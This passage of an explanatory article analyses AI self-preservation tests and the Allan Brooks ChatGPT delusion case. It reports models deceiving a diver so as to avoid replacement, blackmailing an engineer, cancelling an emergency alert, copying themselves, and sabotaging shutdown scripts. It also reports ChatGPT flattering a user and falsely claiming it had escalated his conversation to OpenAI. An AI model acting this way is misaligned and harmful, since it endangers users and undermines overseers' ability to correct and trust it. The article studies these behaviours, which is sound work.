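The multiplier is 3.18 here instead of 1.96 because four observations give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval now runs from about 10% to 85%. Running each of the four prompts 10,000 times would hardly narrow it, but writing 40 more scenarios would narrow it a great deal. Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of possible ones, and a tester who writes his own scenarios isn't sampling at random.

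Extra prompts need not take much money or time. In Frazier and Adler, Adler recalled that his sycophancy test took maybe 20 cents and an hour of his time. Inventing good scenarios takes longer than running them, but still only days.

### What the two options leave out

A model that chose at random between Adler's two options would stay in place half the time. Compared with that, 72% is a moderate lean towards staying and 18% is a strong lean towards handing over. But someone choosing software to keep divers alive would want a rate close to zero and would find even 18% alarming.

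The option to stay also combines keeping the old software running with deceiving the user about it. GPT-4o could not openly refuse, ask how anyone knew the new system was safer, or suggest waiting until the diver had surfaced, any of which a cautious engineer might do. If a model has learned from its training text that people should not swap safety software during an emergency, it can act on that lesson in Adler's test only by deceiving the user.

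Adding an honest refusal as a third option would show how much this matters. If the 72% then split into 60% open refusals and 12% pretending, GPT-4o would look stubborn or over-cautious, and a user could overrule it. If it still pretended 70% of the time despite being able to refuse openly, the result would be much worse than the one Adler reported.

A commenter on *Self-aware LLMs?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, raised a similar objection to an Anthropic test in which a model could either blackmail an engineer or accept its replacement. The commenter thought that by leaving only those options, the researchers had told the model which response they wanted. This is too strong, since the model could still accept replacement, as its makers would have hoped. But a short list of options does give the model a hint. In the ScubaGPT scenario, the person asking for the replacement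 also lists pretending as an option, and a model trained to be helpful may treat anything on the list as permitted.

### Whether GPT-4o recognised the test

Adler checked ChatGPT for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises it is being tested. He showed it the ScubaGPT scenario and asked whether it thought this was a test, and it said yes roughly 100% of the time. Adler noted that this could make the results less worrying, because the model might choose differently if it believed the situation was real.

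Zeff describes this finding as ChatGPT knowing that it is being tested. The evidence is a little weaker than that. The question itself suggests that the scenario might be a test, and ChatGPT might say yes to many things when asked in this way. To find out, a tester would put the same question about genuine conversations and subtract:

ability to recognise tests = share of tests it calls a test − share of genuine conversations it calls a test

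If ChatGPT labeled 100% of Adler's scenarios as tests but also labeled 90% of real questions from divers as tests, it would score only 10 points on telling them apart. Even a high score would not show whether GPT-4o used this information when it made its choice, because it gave its verdict in answer to a separate question.

Adler and other researchers have also raised the opposite concern, that a model which can spot tests may behave well during them and badly afterwards. GPT-4o's results don't fit that pattern, because a model that hid bad behaviour whenever it detected a test would have handed over to the safer software, and GPT-4o often didn't. Its bad choices might still reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

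### Anthropic's test of 16 models

A month before Adler's post, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4 would threaten blackmail to avoid being replaced. In the test, the model was an assistant at a fictional firm, with access to email. Some messages implied that the firm would soon take it offline and replace it, and others suggested that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, a secondhand account of several such studies, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in about 84% of runs.

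Later in June 2025, Anthropic published a much larger study of 16 models from several developers. Salib (2025), a law professor, describes it in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* as a test of whether models would devise and carry out harmful plans on their own to keep themselves running. Besides the blackmail scenario, the study included one in which a model could leak confidential company documents and one in which it could let somebody die. Salib writes that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail and corporate espionage.

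The lethal scenario is the closest to Adler's. The model monitored emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. An executive who planned to replace it became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which set off an automatic alert. News Ghana reports that the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time on average, and that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did so in 94% of runs. DeepSeek R1's reasoning text described cancelling as severe but guaranteed to prevent the executive from shutting it down.

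That is stronger evidence than anything GPT-4o produced in Adler's tests, because the model wrote down a link between the harmful act and its own continued operation. Written reasoning does not always reflect what produced an answer, but here it is consistent with the act. Anthropic also gave many of its models a goal, such as serving American interests, and could vary the goal and the threat of replacement separately. Some models blackmailed when threatened with replacement even without a conflict over goals, which Anthropic took as a hint of self-preservation for its own sake. The harmful behaviour continued when Anthropic added explicit warnings against causing harm.

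The scenarios were extreme by design. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark Willison reproduced, that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. A tester with that aim keeps looking until he finds a scenario that produces the behaviour. The rates of 60% and 84% therefore show what models can do under strong pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how often models would do the same in ordinary use. Adler's scenarios were also artificial, but he reported the mild results alongside the dramatic ones.

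### Four explanations

Researchers and commentators have explained results like these in at least four ways. One is that the model has a drive to persist. It may value its own continuation in itself, or as a means to its other goals. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes made unauthorised copies of itself on outside servers when it believed that its makers would retrain it against its current values, which fits the second version. That version is harder to apply to the ScubaGPT scenario, because the only goal Adler gave the model was to protect the diver.

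Another explanation is that the model is completing a familiar story. Its training text includes a great deal of fiction in which a computer refuses to let people switch it off. When a prompt tells the model that it is an AI about to be replaced and offers it a chance to deceive its owner, the model is likely to continue with that plot. *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier OpenAI model, quotes a writer who expected people to make this argument and still thought the behaviour notable. The Language Log post suggests a related idea, that models may copy whole patterns of goal-directed interaction from people, as well as sequences of words.

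Deceiving a diver would still be unsafe if the model did it to imitate a film character. But developers would have no hidden goal to find and remove, and could instead change the training text or the character the model plays.

The model may also face conflicting instructions. Adler told GPT-4o that it was ScubaGPT, which gave it a continuing job, and then told it that he wanted someone else to do that job. It had no rule for deciding which instruction took priority. The conflict was stronger in Anthropic's tests, because the model had a goal and learned that the company no longer shared it.

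Finally, the result may come from a preference unrelated to survival, such as a tendency for GPT-4o to pick the second option, the longer one, or the one that leaves a working system alone. Sycophancy tests have the same weakness.

A few changes to Adler's test would help to separate the four.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to persist | Put GPT-4o in charge of replacing an ordinary alarm program instead of itself | It hands over far more often than when it faces replacement |
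| A story that follows fiction | Rewrite the scenario as a dull maintenance request, with no mention of an AI | It stays in place much less often |
| A conflict of instructions | Add a rule that handing over to safer software outranks everything else | It hands over almost every time |
| An unrelated preference | Swap the order of the options and change their length and labels | Its choice follows the order, length or labels |

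The alarm program gives the most direct measure of self-preservation:

self-preservation effect = chance of keeping the old software when it is GPT-4o itself − chance of keeping the old software when it is the alarm program

If GPT-4o kept itself in place in 72% of runs and kept the alarm program in 70%, only 2 percentage points would be specific to keeping itself, and the rest would be a general reluctance to switch. If it kept the alarm program in 60% of runs, the effect would be 12 points. But with 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so a tester could not rule out an effect of zero. With 400 runs of each, the margin falls to about 6.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 12-point effect from zero.

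More than one explanation could be right. A model might follow a familiar plot only when its instructions leave it free to, in which case both the dull rewrite and the added rule would lower the rate. Running the four changes in combination is therefore better than running them one at a time.

### Changing the instructions

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has directly tested whether instructions explain this behaviour. News Ghana describes its basic experiment, in which Palisade gave o3 simple maths problems and warned it partway through that the computer would shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Critics replied that o3 had only been trying to finish its work. Palisade then told the model that it must allow the shutdown even if its work was unfinished, and that this instruction took priority over all others.

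The results differed by model. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test once they had the new instruction, which suggests that the earlier conflict had caused their resistance. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted with or without it. But some OpenAI models still disobeyed, and Musk's Grok 4 resisted most often. News Ghana gives its rate of sabotage as 92.6% at first, 72% with the explicit instruction, and 97% when the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority. If Grok 4 had resisted only because it was unclear which instruction took priority, that last change should have lowered the rate.

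Other researchers have found that models complied with shutdown 100% of the time in simple scenarios where nothing in the instructions conflicted with the model's goal. This contradicts Palisade's findings less than it seems to, because Palisade's models still had maths problems to finish, so even a clear instruction to allow shutdown competed with a task. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a clear instruction.

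Results for two models count against a fixed drive to persist. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in most of Palisade's runs, but Adler found no sign of self-preservation in it. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in most of Anthropic's runs but never resisted shutdown in Palisade's. A model with a strong, general drive to stay running should show it in more than one kind of test. A weaker drive that appears only in some conditions would still fit these results, but the conditions would then explain most of the variation. Deliberative alignment also looks like a less complete answer than it did in June 2025, since reasoning about safety policy did not keep o3 from disabling a shutdown script.

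Another group later used Anthropic's published code to re-run its three scenarios with five newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 4.1. They gave the models one of four goals or none, and ran every combination of scenario and goal ten times, or 150 runs per model for each version of the instructions. Repeated warnings not to harm humans and threats to shut down any model that caused harm both did little. A ranked list of goals, inspired in part by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, worked better, and making the ranking more specific helped further.

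This is good evidence that conflicting goals cause a large share of the harm. A plain warning leaves the model to decide whether avoiding harm matters more than its assigned goal, while a ranking settles this in advance. But the ranking did not eliminate the harm in every model. Which goal a model had hardly mattered, because it could use any goal to justify what it did. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the worst of the five, treated the scenarios as puzzles and kept reasoning its way towards a harmful solution until the instructions forbade that sort of rationalising. Its behaviour was closer to puzzle-solving than to self-preservation.

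### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 caused no harm in any version of the re-run, and they behaved better on these scenarios than their predecessors had. Zero harmful runs in 150 would be unlikely if the true average rate were above about 2%. Ten runs of a single combination are much weaker evidence, since a model that misbehaves a quarter of the time would still get through ten runs without causing harm about one time in 18.

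It is less clear that they would behave better elsewhere. Anthropic had published its scenarios and code, so later models may have been trained on descriptions of them. Claude usually recognised in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated, even with Anthropic's original wording. When the group told the models outright that they were in an evaluation and made them acknowledge it, the models behaved only slightly better and still often caused harm. Recognising the test therefore explains little of the result for models like Gemini. It could explain much more of a perfect score, because a model that had already recognised the scenario had no reason to change its behaviour when told it was a test.

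Researchers may be able to get around this by changing the model's internal activity. The same group reported that it could reduce test awareness using sparse autoencoders, tools that pick out individual features in that activity so that researchers can strengthen or weaken them. If a model still handed over to the safer software with its test awareness reduced, its good behaviour would be more convincing. Adler could not have done this because he had no access to the inside of GPT-4o.

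Rogelberg (2026) reported for Fortune on a study of "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other AI models from shutdown. The researchers concluded that it was "a real and measurable phenomenon across frontier AI models". A drive to persist cannot explain this behaviour, because protecting another model does nothing for a model's own survival. The models could be imitating fiction, where loyalty among machines is another old theme, or they could be generally reluctant to destroy things that seem valuable. The study is a reason to use an ordinary alarm program as the comparison in a repeat of Adler's test, because GPT-4o might also protect a program that it took for another AI.

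Together, these studies suggest that conflicting instructions and the framing of the scenario explain the models' behaviour better than a general drive to persist. This fits Adler's results, in which the same model stayed in place 18% or 72% of the time depending on the scenario. The studies don't fully rule out such a drive in particular models, and Grok 4's behaviour under clear instructions is the hardest result to explain without one. Nobody has published the comparison with an ordinary program that would come closest to settling the question for GPT-4o.

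Adler told Zeff that self-preservation was "a real concern today, just not in a catastrophic sense", and that AI systems respond very strangely to different prompts. He recommended that AI companies build better monitoring to catch the behaviour and test their models more rigorously before release. Both recommendations hold whichever explanation is right, because a diver would be in the same danger whatever had led the software to pretend. A company that really did sell diving software would also have the simpler safeguard of checking for itself which program was running, since the deception in Adler's scenario works only on someone who relies on the model's own account.

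## The Allan Brooks transcript and how one delusion grew

Adler made up the users in his first two tests, but in October 2025 he published an analysis of a real user's conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter and father who lives near Toronto, had spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that the fate of the world depended on a mathematical discovery he and ChatGPT had made. Adler read the transcript with Brooks's permission and looked for points where OpenAI could have stepped in.

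Press reports often call such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disordered thinking as well as false beliefs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "delusions". Psychiatry's standard manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. A chatbot-linked delusion is a false, fixed belief that grows or hardens while someone uses a chatbot.

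### Three weeks in May

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) told the story in The New York Times on 8 August. Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for more than two years, and in May he was discussing thought experiments with it. He came to believe he had found a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption, take down the internet and power a levitation beam and a force-field vest. He thought someone was watching him, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies. His health, work and family life suffered.

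Hill and Freedman put Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT at 300 hours over 21 days. That averages more than 14 hours a day, leaving less than ten for sleep, meals, work and his children.

Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was just hyping him up, and it told him more than fifty times that the discovery was real, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who reviewed several such cases for a psychiatry podcast. The repeated answers added little evidence to the first because they were not independent. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier assurances make another one more likely. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the Times that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become absurd, as Longreads recounts.

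Brooks broke out of the delusion with the help of a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had not spent three weeks agreeing with him, and this may have mattered more than any difference in quality between it and ChatGPT. When researchers at City University of New York and King's College London later tested several chatbots with a simulated delusional user, Gemini was among those that encouraged the delusions, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

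Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, blamed sycophancy when she spoke to the Times. But OpenAI had withdrawn its overly flattering update to GPT-4o at the end of April, before Brooks's three weeks began, so that update alone can't explain the problem in his chats. OpenAI told the Times that it was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right". Role play may be part of the explanation, since ChatGPT could have been continuing a familiar plot, as it may have done in Adler's shutdown tests. But Brooks kept asking whether it was real, which people seldom do when they know they are playing a game.

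When the Times published the story, it disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. It had shown the transcript to outside experts and to OpenAI before publication.

### Reports that ChatGPT never made

The most striking finding in Adler's post, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, comes from the end of the transcript, after Brooks had realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging a fantasy. Brooks wanted OpenAI to know so that it could protect other users, and he told ChatGPT that someone had to report the conversation immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI".

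Brooks asked ChatGPT to prove that it was reporting itself. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, it answered that phrases such as "report yourself" and "I'm in distress" automatically set off a critical moderation flag, and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the session by hand. It also said that it had set off a flag itself. When Brooks asked about the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that it had submitted multiple critical flags and that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

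ChatGPT cannot send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged one. Adler knew this from his four years at the company. But *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he found ChatGPT's claims to the contrary so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability since he left, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not. This is the best-supported finding in the analysis, because the transcript records the claims and OpenAI says they were false.

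Both journalists describe ChatGPT as lying, which suggests that it knew the truth and meant to deceive Brooks. The transcript can't establish that. A language model may generate a promise to escalate a complaint only because such promises usually follow angry complaints in customer-service writing. Either way, a user who believes that ChatGPT has reported a problem may not report it himself. Adler mentions another distressed user, killed in a confrontation with police in April 2025, who had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

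Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and offered the full transcripts. He said that the experience had harmed him severely and that he feared for other users. He described how ChatGPT had urged him to report security vulnerabilities to the National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam. After an exchange with an automated screener, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He wrote back that he was reporting psychological harm and asked the team to pass his report to the company's Trust and Safety or legal staff. The next reply was a general message about hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up, and encouraged him to press the thumbs-down button on replies that were wrong or otherwise problematic.

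Thumbs-down is a poor safeguard in a case like this, because a user who believes he is saving the world has no reason to press it, and by the time he does, the harm has happened. Such ratings had also helped make GPT-4o too agreeable in April. The support exchange is only one complaint, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it handled other complaints better.

### Running OpenAI's own classifiers on the chats

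Adler then tested whether software could have spotted the problem while it was happening. He used classifiers that OpenAI had built in research with the MIT Media Lab on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe the first version, a set of 25 classifiers that they ran on more than three million conversations. They also published the prompts for this set and a larger second one, so anyone can apply the classifiers to a conversation.

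The first version starts by applying five broad classifiers to a whole conversation to detect loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence on the chatbot. It then runs the narrower classifiers linked to each one that returns yes. Of the twenty narrower classifiers, twelve apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to a message together with its reply. Each is a short prompt that contains one message, the preceding ones for context, and a single question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. A language model answers yes, no or unsure.

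Landymore reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in Brooks's transcript for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. Adler concluded that "the concerning signs were there" for anyone at OpenAI who had used the company's own tools.

Landymore does not say how many messages Adler scored, but even a fairly small random sample would give a usable estimate. With 200 messages, for example, the margin-of-error formula used for the sycophancy tests gives about 5 points either way on a share of 85%. Mistakes by the classifier are a bigger concern, because a larger sample would not reduce them.

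### How classifier errors change the share

A classifier can err in two ways. It can miss a message that has the feature, and it can flag one that lacks it. If the catch rate is the share of true cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other messages that it flags by mistake, then:

flagged share = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the true share:

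true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Nobody has published these two rates for Brooks's chats, so the ones in the table are invented. They show how far the true share could be from a flagged share of 85%.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | True share of messages with unwavering agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 93% |
| 95% | 10% | 88% |
| 95% | 50% | 78% |
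| 95% | 75% | 50% |

Ordinary classification errors hardly change the flagged share, and in the first two rows they make it too low. The share would be far too high only if the classifier flagged most of the messages that don't qualify. That could happen here, because "unwavering agreement" is vague, and a language model might apply it to any polite reply that raises no objection.

Phang and colleagues checked their classifiers against only a small set of internal examples. They expected some misclassification and recommended treating the results as descriptive statistics about groups of conversations rather than a precise account of any one exchange.

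Moore and colleagues did a fuller check in their study of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers described 28 things that a user or chatbot might do, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check 391,562 messages for them, and compared a sample of 560 with their own hand-assigned labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two raters agree no more often than chance and one when they always agree. Kappa between the model and the researchers was 0.566. If each had marked a behavior as present about half the time, they would have agreed on about 78% of labels. The researchers agreed with one another only a little better, at 0.613, which suggests that the model's disagreement with them arises partly because people differ about what counts.

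### The missing comparison with ordinary chats

Even with a perfect classifier, the 85% would be hard to interpret, because Landymore reports no matching figure for ordinary conversations. Much of what people ask of ChatGPT, such as shortening an email, gives it nothing to disagree with. If a classifier found unwavering agreement in 80% of ordinary replies, Brooks's rate would be only 5 points higher. If the ordinary rate were 20%, his would be more than four times as high, and a safety team could easily have picked him out.

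Phang and colleagues found that such rates vary widely. Their classifiers flagged personal questions far more often than pet names, and most flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. A fair comparison would therefore need similar chats, meaning long typed conversations about the user's own ideas. The best might be Brooks's own earlier chats, if he has kept them. He had used ChatGPT for two years before May 2025, so a sudden rise in the flagged share would suggest that the conversation had changed rather than Brooks himself.

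Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages across their 19 users. Their figure is close to Adler's even though they used different labels and a different program, so his result is less likely to come from a quirk of OpenAI's classifiers. But they too studied only people who had come to harm, and they warn that the behaviours they counted are not unique to delusional conversations. They also recruited some participants through news coverage and a support group, so their chats and Adler's may overlap.

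The researchers also found that messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. They could not tell whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who talk for a long time become attached.

Psychiatric News describes an experiment with the control that both analyses lack. Researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts containing psychotic ideas and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and language, and two clinicians independently rated the replies. For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher on the psychotic prompts. This is good evidence that ChatGPT handled such ideas badly, though each test was a single message and Brooks's delusion grew over three weeks.

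### Adler's recommendations

Adler draws several practical recommendations from the transcript. The easiest is that chatbots should describe their own abilities accurately. A company knows whether its chatbot can contact staff, so it can train the model to answer that question correctly and put the answer in the system prompt. A tester could check the result in an afternoon by asking the model many times, in different emotional tones, to report a conversation to the company. Adler points out that everyone would benefit, including people who only want to know whether ChatGPT can send an email.

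He also wants companies to staff their support teams properly. Nolan quotes him as saying that people hope there are humans underneath the system "catching the worst edge cases", and that this safety net seems not to have worked for Brooks. Brooks wrote to OpenAI only after he had escaped the delusion, so better support would not have prevented it. But his messages described the failure in detail and could have led the company to look for similar conversations.

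Running safety classifiers on live chats is harder, because chatbot-linked delusions are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were delusional, and a classifier caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 90 delusional conversations and 4,995 others in every 100,000. Fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be delusional, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless chats.

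Long conversations make detection easier if the company counts how many messages the classifier flags. For example, it could look for 15 flagged messages in any 20. If the classifier flags 85% of messages in a conversation like Brooks's, about 93% of 20-message stretches would reach that number. If it flags 20% of messages in ordinary conversations, a stretch would almost never reach 15 by chance. Flagging a whole conversation after a single flagged message would not work, because a false-alarm rate of just 1% per message would flag 63% of harmless 100-message conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their first version has this bias when it labels whole conversations.

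This arithmetic treats each message as independent, which makes the signal look stronger than it is. Someone planning a surprise party with ChatGPT might set off a long run of false alarms, because one cheerful reply follows another. The arithmetic still supports Adler's view that the signal was strong enough to use, if the rate in ordinary chats is much lower.

Such monitoring would have been new for OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Altman and other executives had received odd emails as early as March 2025 from people who said ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. They write that the company's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress.

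Reading more chats raises privacy concerns, which the method used in the research with MIT could partly address. In that study, software labelled the conversations and no employee read them. A company could do the same and let the software act before any person looked at a conversation, for instance by passing it to a more cautious model.

Finally, Adler proposes that ChatGPT nudge people to end long chats and start new ones. A new chat removes most of the earlier text that pushes the model towards agreeing again, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT's memory limits the benefit, because a new chat that draws on remembered details of the user's supposed discovery may continue where the old one stopped. The nudge would work better if it also offered to leave those memories out.

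Adler told Nolan that he doesn't think these problems are intrinsic to AI or impossible to solve. He had been more pessimistic about flattery, which he thought nobody could fully fix for now. The two views are consistent if a company can limit the damage from a flattering model through other parts of the product.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, drawing on advice from mental-health experts. It said ChatGPT now directs people to professional help, has stronger protections on sensitive subjects and suggests breaks during long sessions.

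OpenAI had announced much of this before Adler's post. In early August 2025, four days before the Times published its story, it said that it would make ChatGPT better at detecting emotional distress. Later that month it described plans to send some conversations to human reviewers when a user showed a risk of physical harm. These measures come close to two of Adler's proposals. However, a reminder to take a break is weaker than a push towards a new chat, because the user can come back to the same conversation, with its three weeks of agreement. Human review for threats of violence would not have applied to Brooks, whose messages were about mathematics. In its statement to Nolan, OpenAI mentioned neither the support team's replies nor ChatGPT's false claims about reporting.

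Newer models seem to behave better. In the experiment with neutral prompts, GPT-5 did much better than the free version, although it was still about nine times more likely to do worse on psychotic prompts than on neutral ones. In the simulation that 404 Media describes, the newer ChatGPT model held back, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the user. However, a simulated user follows a script and cannot become more isolated or tired as the days pass.

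### Whether ChatGPT caused the delusion

The transcript shows what ChatGPT said, in what order, and what Brooks had typed just before, so readers can tell who first raised an idea, such as the claim that his formula could break encryption. This matters because it is worse for a chatbot to plant a belief than to go along with one. Adler thinks ChatGPT built up the delusions, including the idea that signals from Brooks's future self were evidence that he could not die.

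The record does not show how much Brooks slept, what his family said to him or what else was worrying him that spring, so there is more than one possible explanation for his talking to a chatbot for 14 hours a day. The conversation may have kept him from sleeping, and lack of sleep can itself disturb thinking. Mania may also have come first. Little sleep, frantic activity and grand ideas are typical early signs of it, and someone entering a manic episode might seek out a conversation partner that never gets tired.

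Several facts support the view that ChatGPT played a large part. Brooks had no psychiatric history and had used ChatGPT for two years without trouble. The false belief grew out of the chats, and ChatGPT supplied the evidence for it. He gave the belief up after another chatbot helped him see through it, whereas people with delusions in the strict sense usually hold on to them when contradicted. Brooks had invited contradiction more than fifty times without getting it from ChatGPT, which makes him look more like someone who put a reasonable question to a very bad source.

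None of this proves that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that there is not yet enough research to say whether such delusions are a new phenomenon or a new outlet for existing tendencies. Stevie Chancellor, one of the researchers who studied the 19 users, thinks AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

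A randomised trial would normally settle a question like this, but one with about a thousand people would rarely include even one case like Brooks's. OpenAI and MIT ran a trial of that size, in which 981 people used ChatGPT in different configurations for 28 days, but it measured loneliness and dependence. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion in a given month (an invented rate), the chance of seeing any among them would be about 9%. Researchers also could not ethically try to produce delusions in participants.

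The transcript can help test whether a better-designed chatbot would have answered Brooks differently. A tester can cut the conversation at a chosen point, give the text so far to another model, and record how often it tells Brooks that the mathematics is wrong. Repeating this at several points would show when each model stops objecting. It would not show how Brooks would have replied to an honest answer, though his repeated questions suggest that he might have listened.

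The transcript also can't show how common such cases are, which OpenAI tried to estimate from its own data later in October 2025.

### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI in Los Angeles Superior Court on 6 November 2025. His was one of seven suits that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed that day. According to a Tech Justice Law Project press release, four of the suits concerned people who had died by suicide, and survivors, including Brooks, brought the other three. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he names three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally as defendants and asks for a jury trial.

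According to Fortune (2025), Brooks's lawyers allege that ChatGPT worked as a "resource tool" for more than two years, then changed without warning and manipulated him into delusions that harmed his finances, reputation and emotional health. On their Tech Justice Law Project page about the case, they also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing and that his breakdown was foreseeable. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support.

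On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy signed the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which addresses the ChatGPT product liability cases as a group. Coordination lets one judge handle similar suits from different counties. The order lists *Enneking* and *Irwin*, which Brooks's lawyers filed on the same day as his suit, and the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, among others. The order covers how the courts will manage the cases and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable for any of the harm.

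If Brooks's case reaches discovery, his lawyers can ask for material that Adler never had. OpenAI's records could show which model versions answered Brooks, whether any automatic system flagged his chats in May, and how the company handled his messages to support.

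## OpenAI's figures on users in mental distress and the dispute over them

Brooks's transcript shows one delusion in detail, but not how many other people have had one. Governments collect statistics on mental illness, but AI companies hold the chat logs. Before OpenAI released any estimates, Adler had called in his newsletter for companies to disclose more. He also warned that they would be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", a remark Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. OpenAI published its estimates on 27 October 2025, and The New York Times ran an essay by Adler criticising them the next day.

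### What public-health records can show

By the summer of 2025, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had published a long article on reported cases of chatbot users in mental distress. A commenter on the article cited figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that emergency visits for mental health had stayed flat. The commenter argued that this is what one would expect if people who were going to have a breakdown anyway happened to be talking to a chatbot at the time. Thought Formation's newsletter article *A technological folie à deux* also stressed that there was no solid epidemiological evidence of a wave of new cases.

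Flat totals are evidence against a very large effect, because hospitals would have noticed if chatbots had doubled the rate of serious mental illness among their users. A smaller effect could exist without showing up in the totals.

A small rise in psychosis caused by chatbots would be hard to detect in national figures. If doctors in a country of 50 million people saw 15,000 new cases a year, half the population used chatbots, and chatbots caused one extra case per 100,000 users each year, there would be 250 extra cases, a rise of less than 2%. (These numbers are invented.) Chance alone would move the yearly count by about 240 in either direction, and other trends could move it further. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) reports that demand for mental-health services in Britain has risen 21% since 2016, or roughly 2% a year. The share of people aged 16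 to 64 with a common mental-health problem rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024, and most of that rise came before ChatGPT existed. These figures cover much more than psychosis, but they show how large the background changes that could hide a chatbot effect are.

Counts of all mental-health emergencies are even less sensitive to a rise in psychosis. If psychosis made up 5% of such visits, a 10% rise in psychosis would raise the total by half a percent. The counts also leave out people who recover at home, and they do not identify cases of "AI psychosis" because it is not a diagnosis that hospitals record. Chatbots can also raise the count by persuading frightened users to see a doctor, or lower it by assuring manic users that they are well.

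### The October estimates

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimated that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share may have an unusual emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

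Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so the shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI noted that some people show more than one kind of risk, so the three numbers should not be added together. The company called such conversations extremely rare, while Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* described the first group, about one user in 1,400, as a sizable proportion of users.

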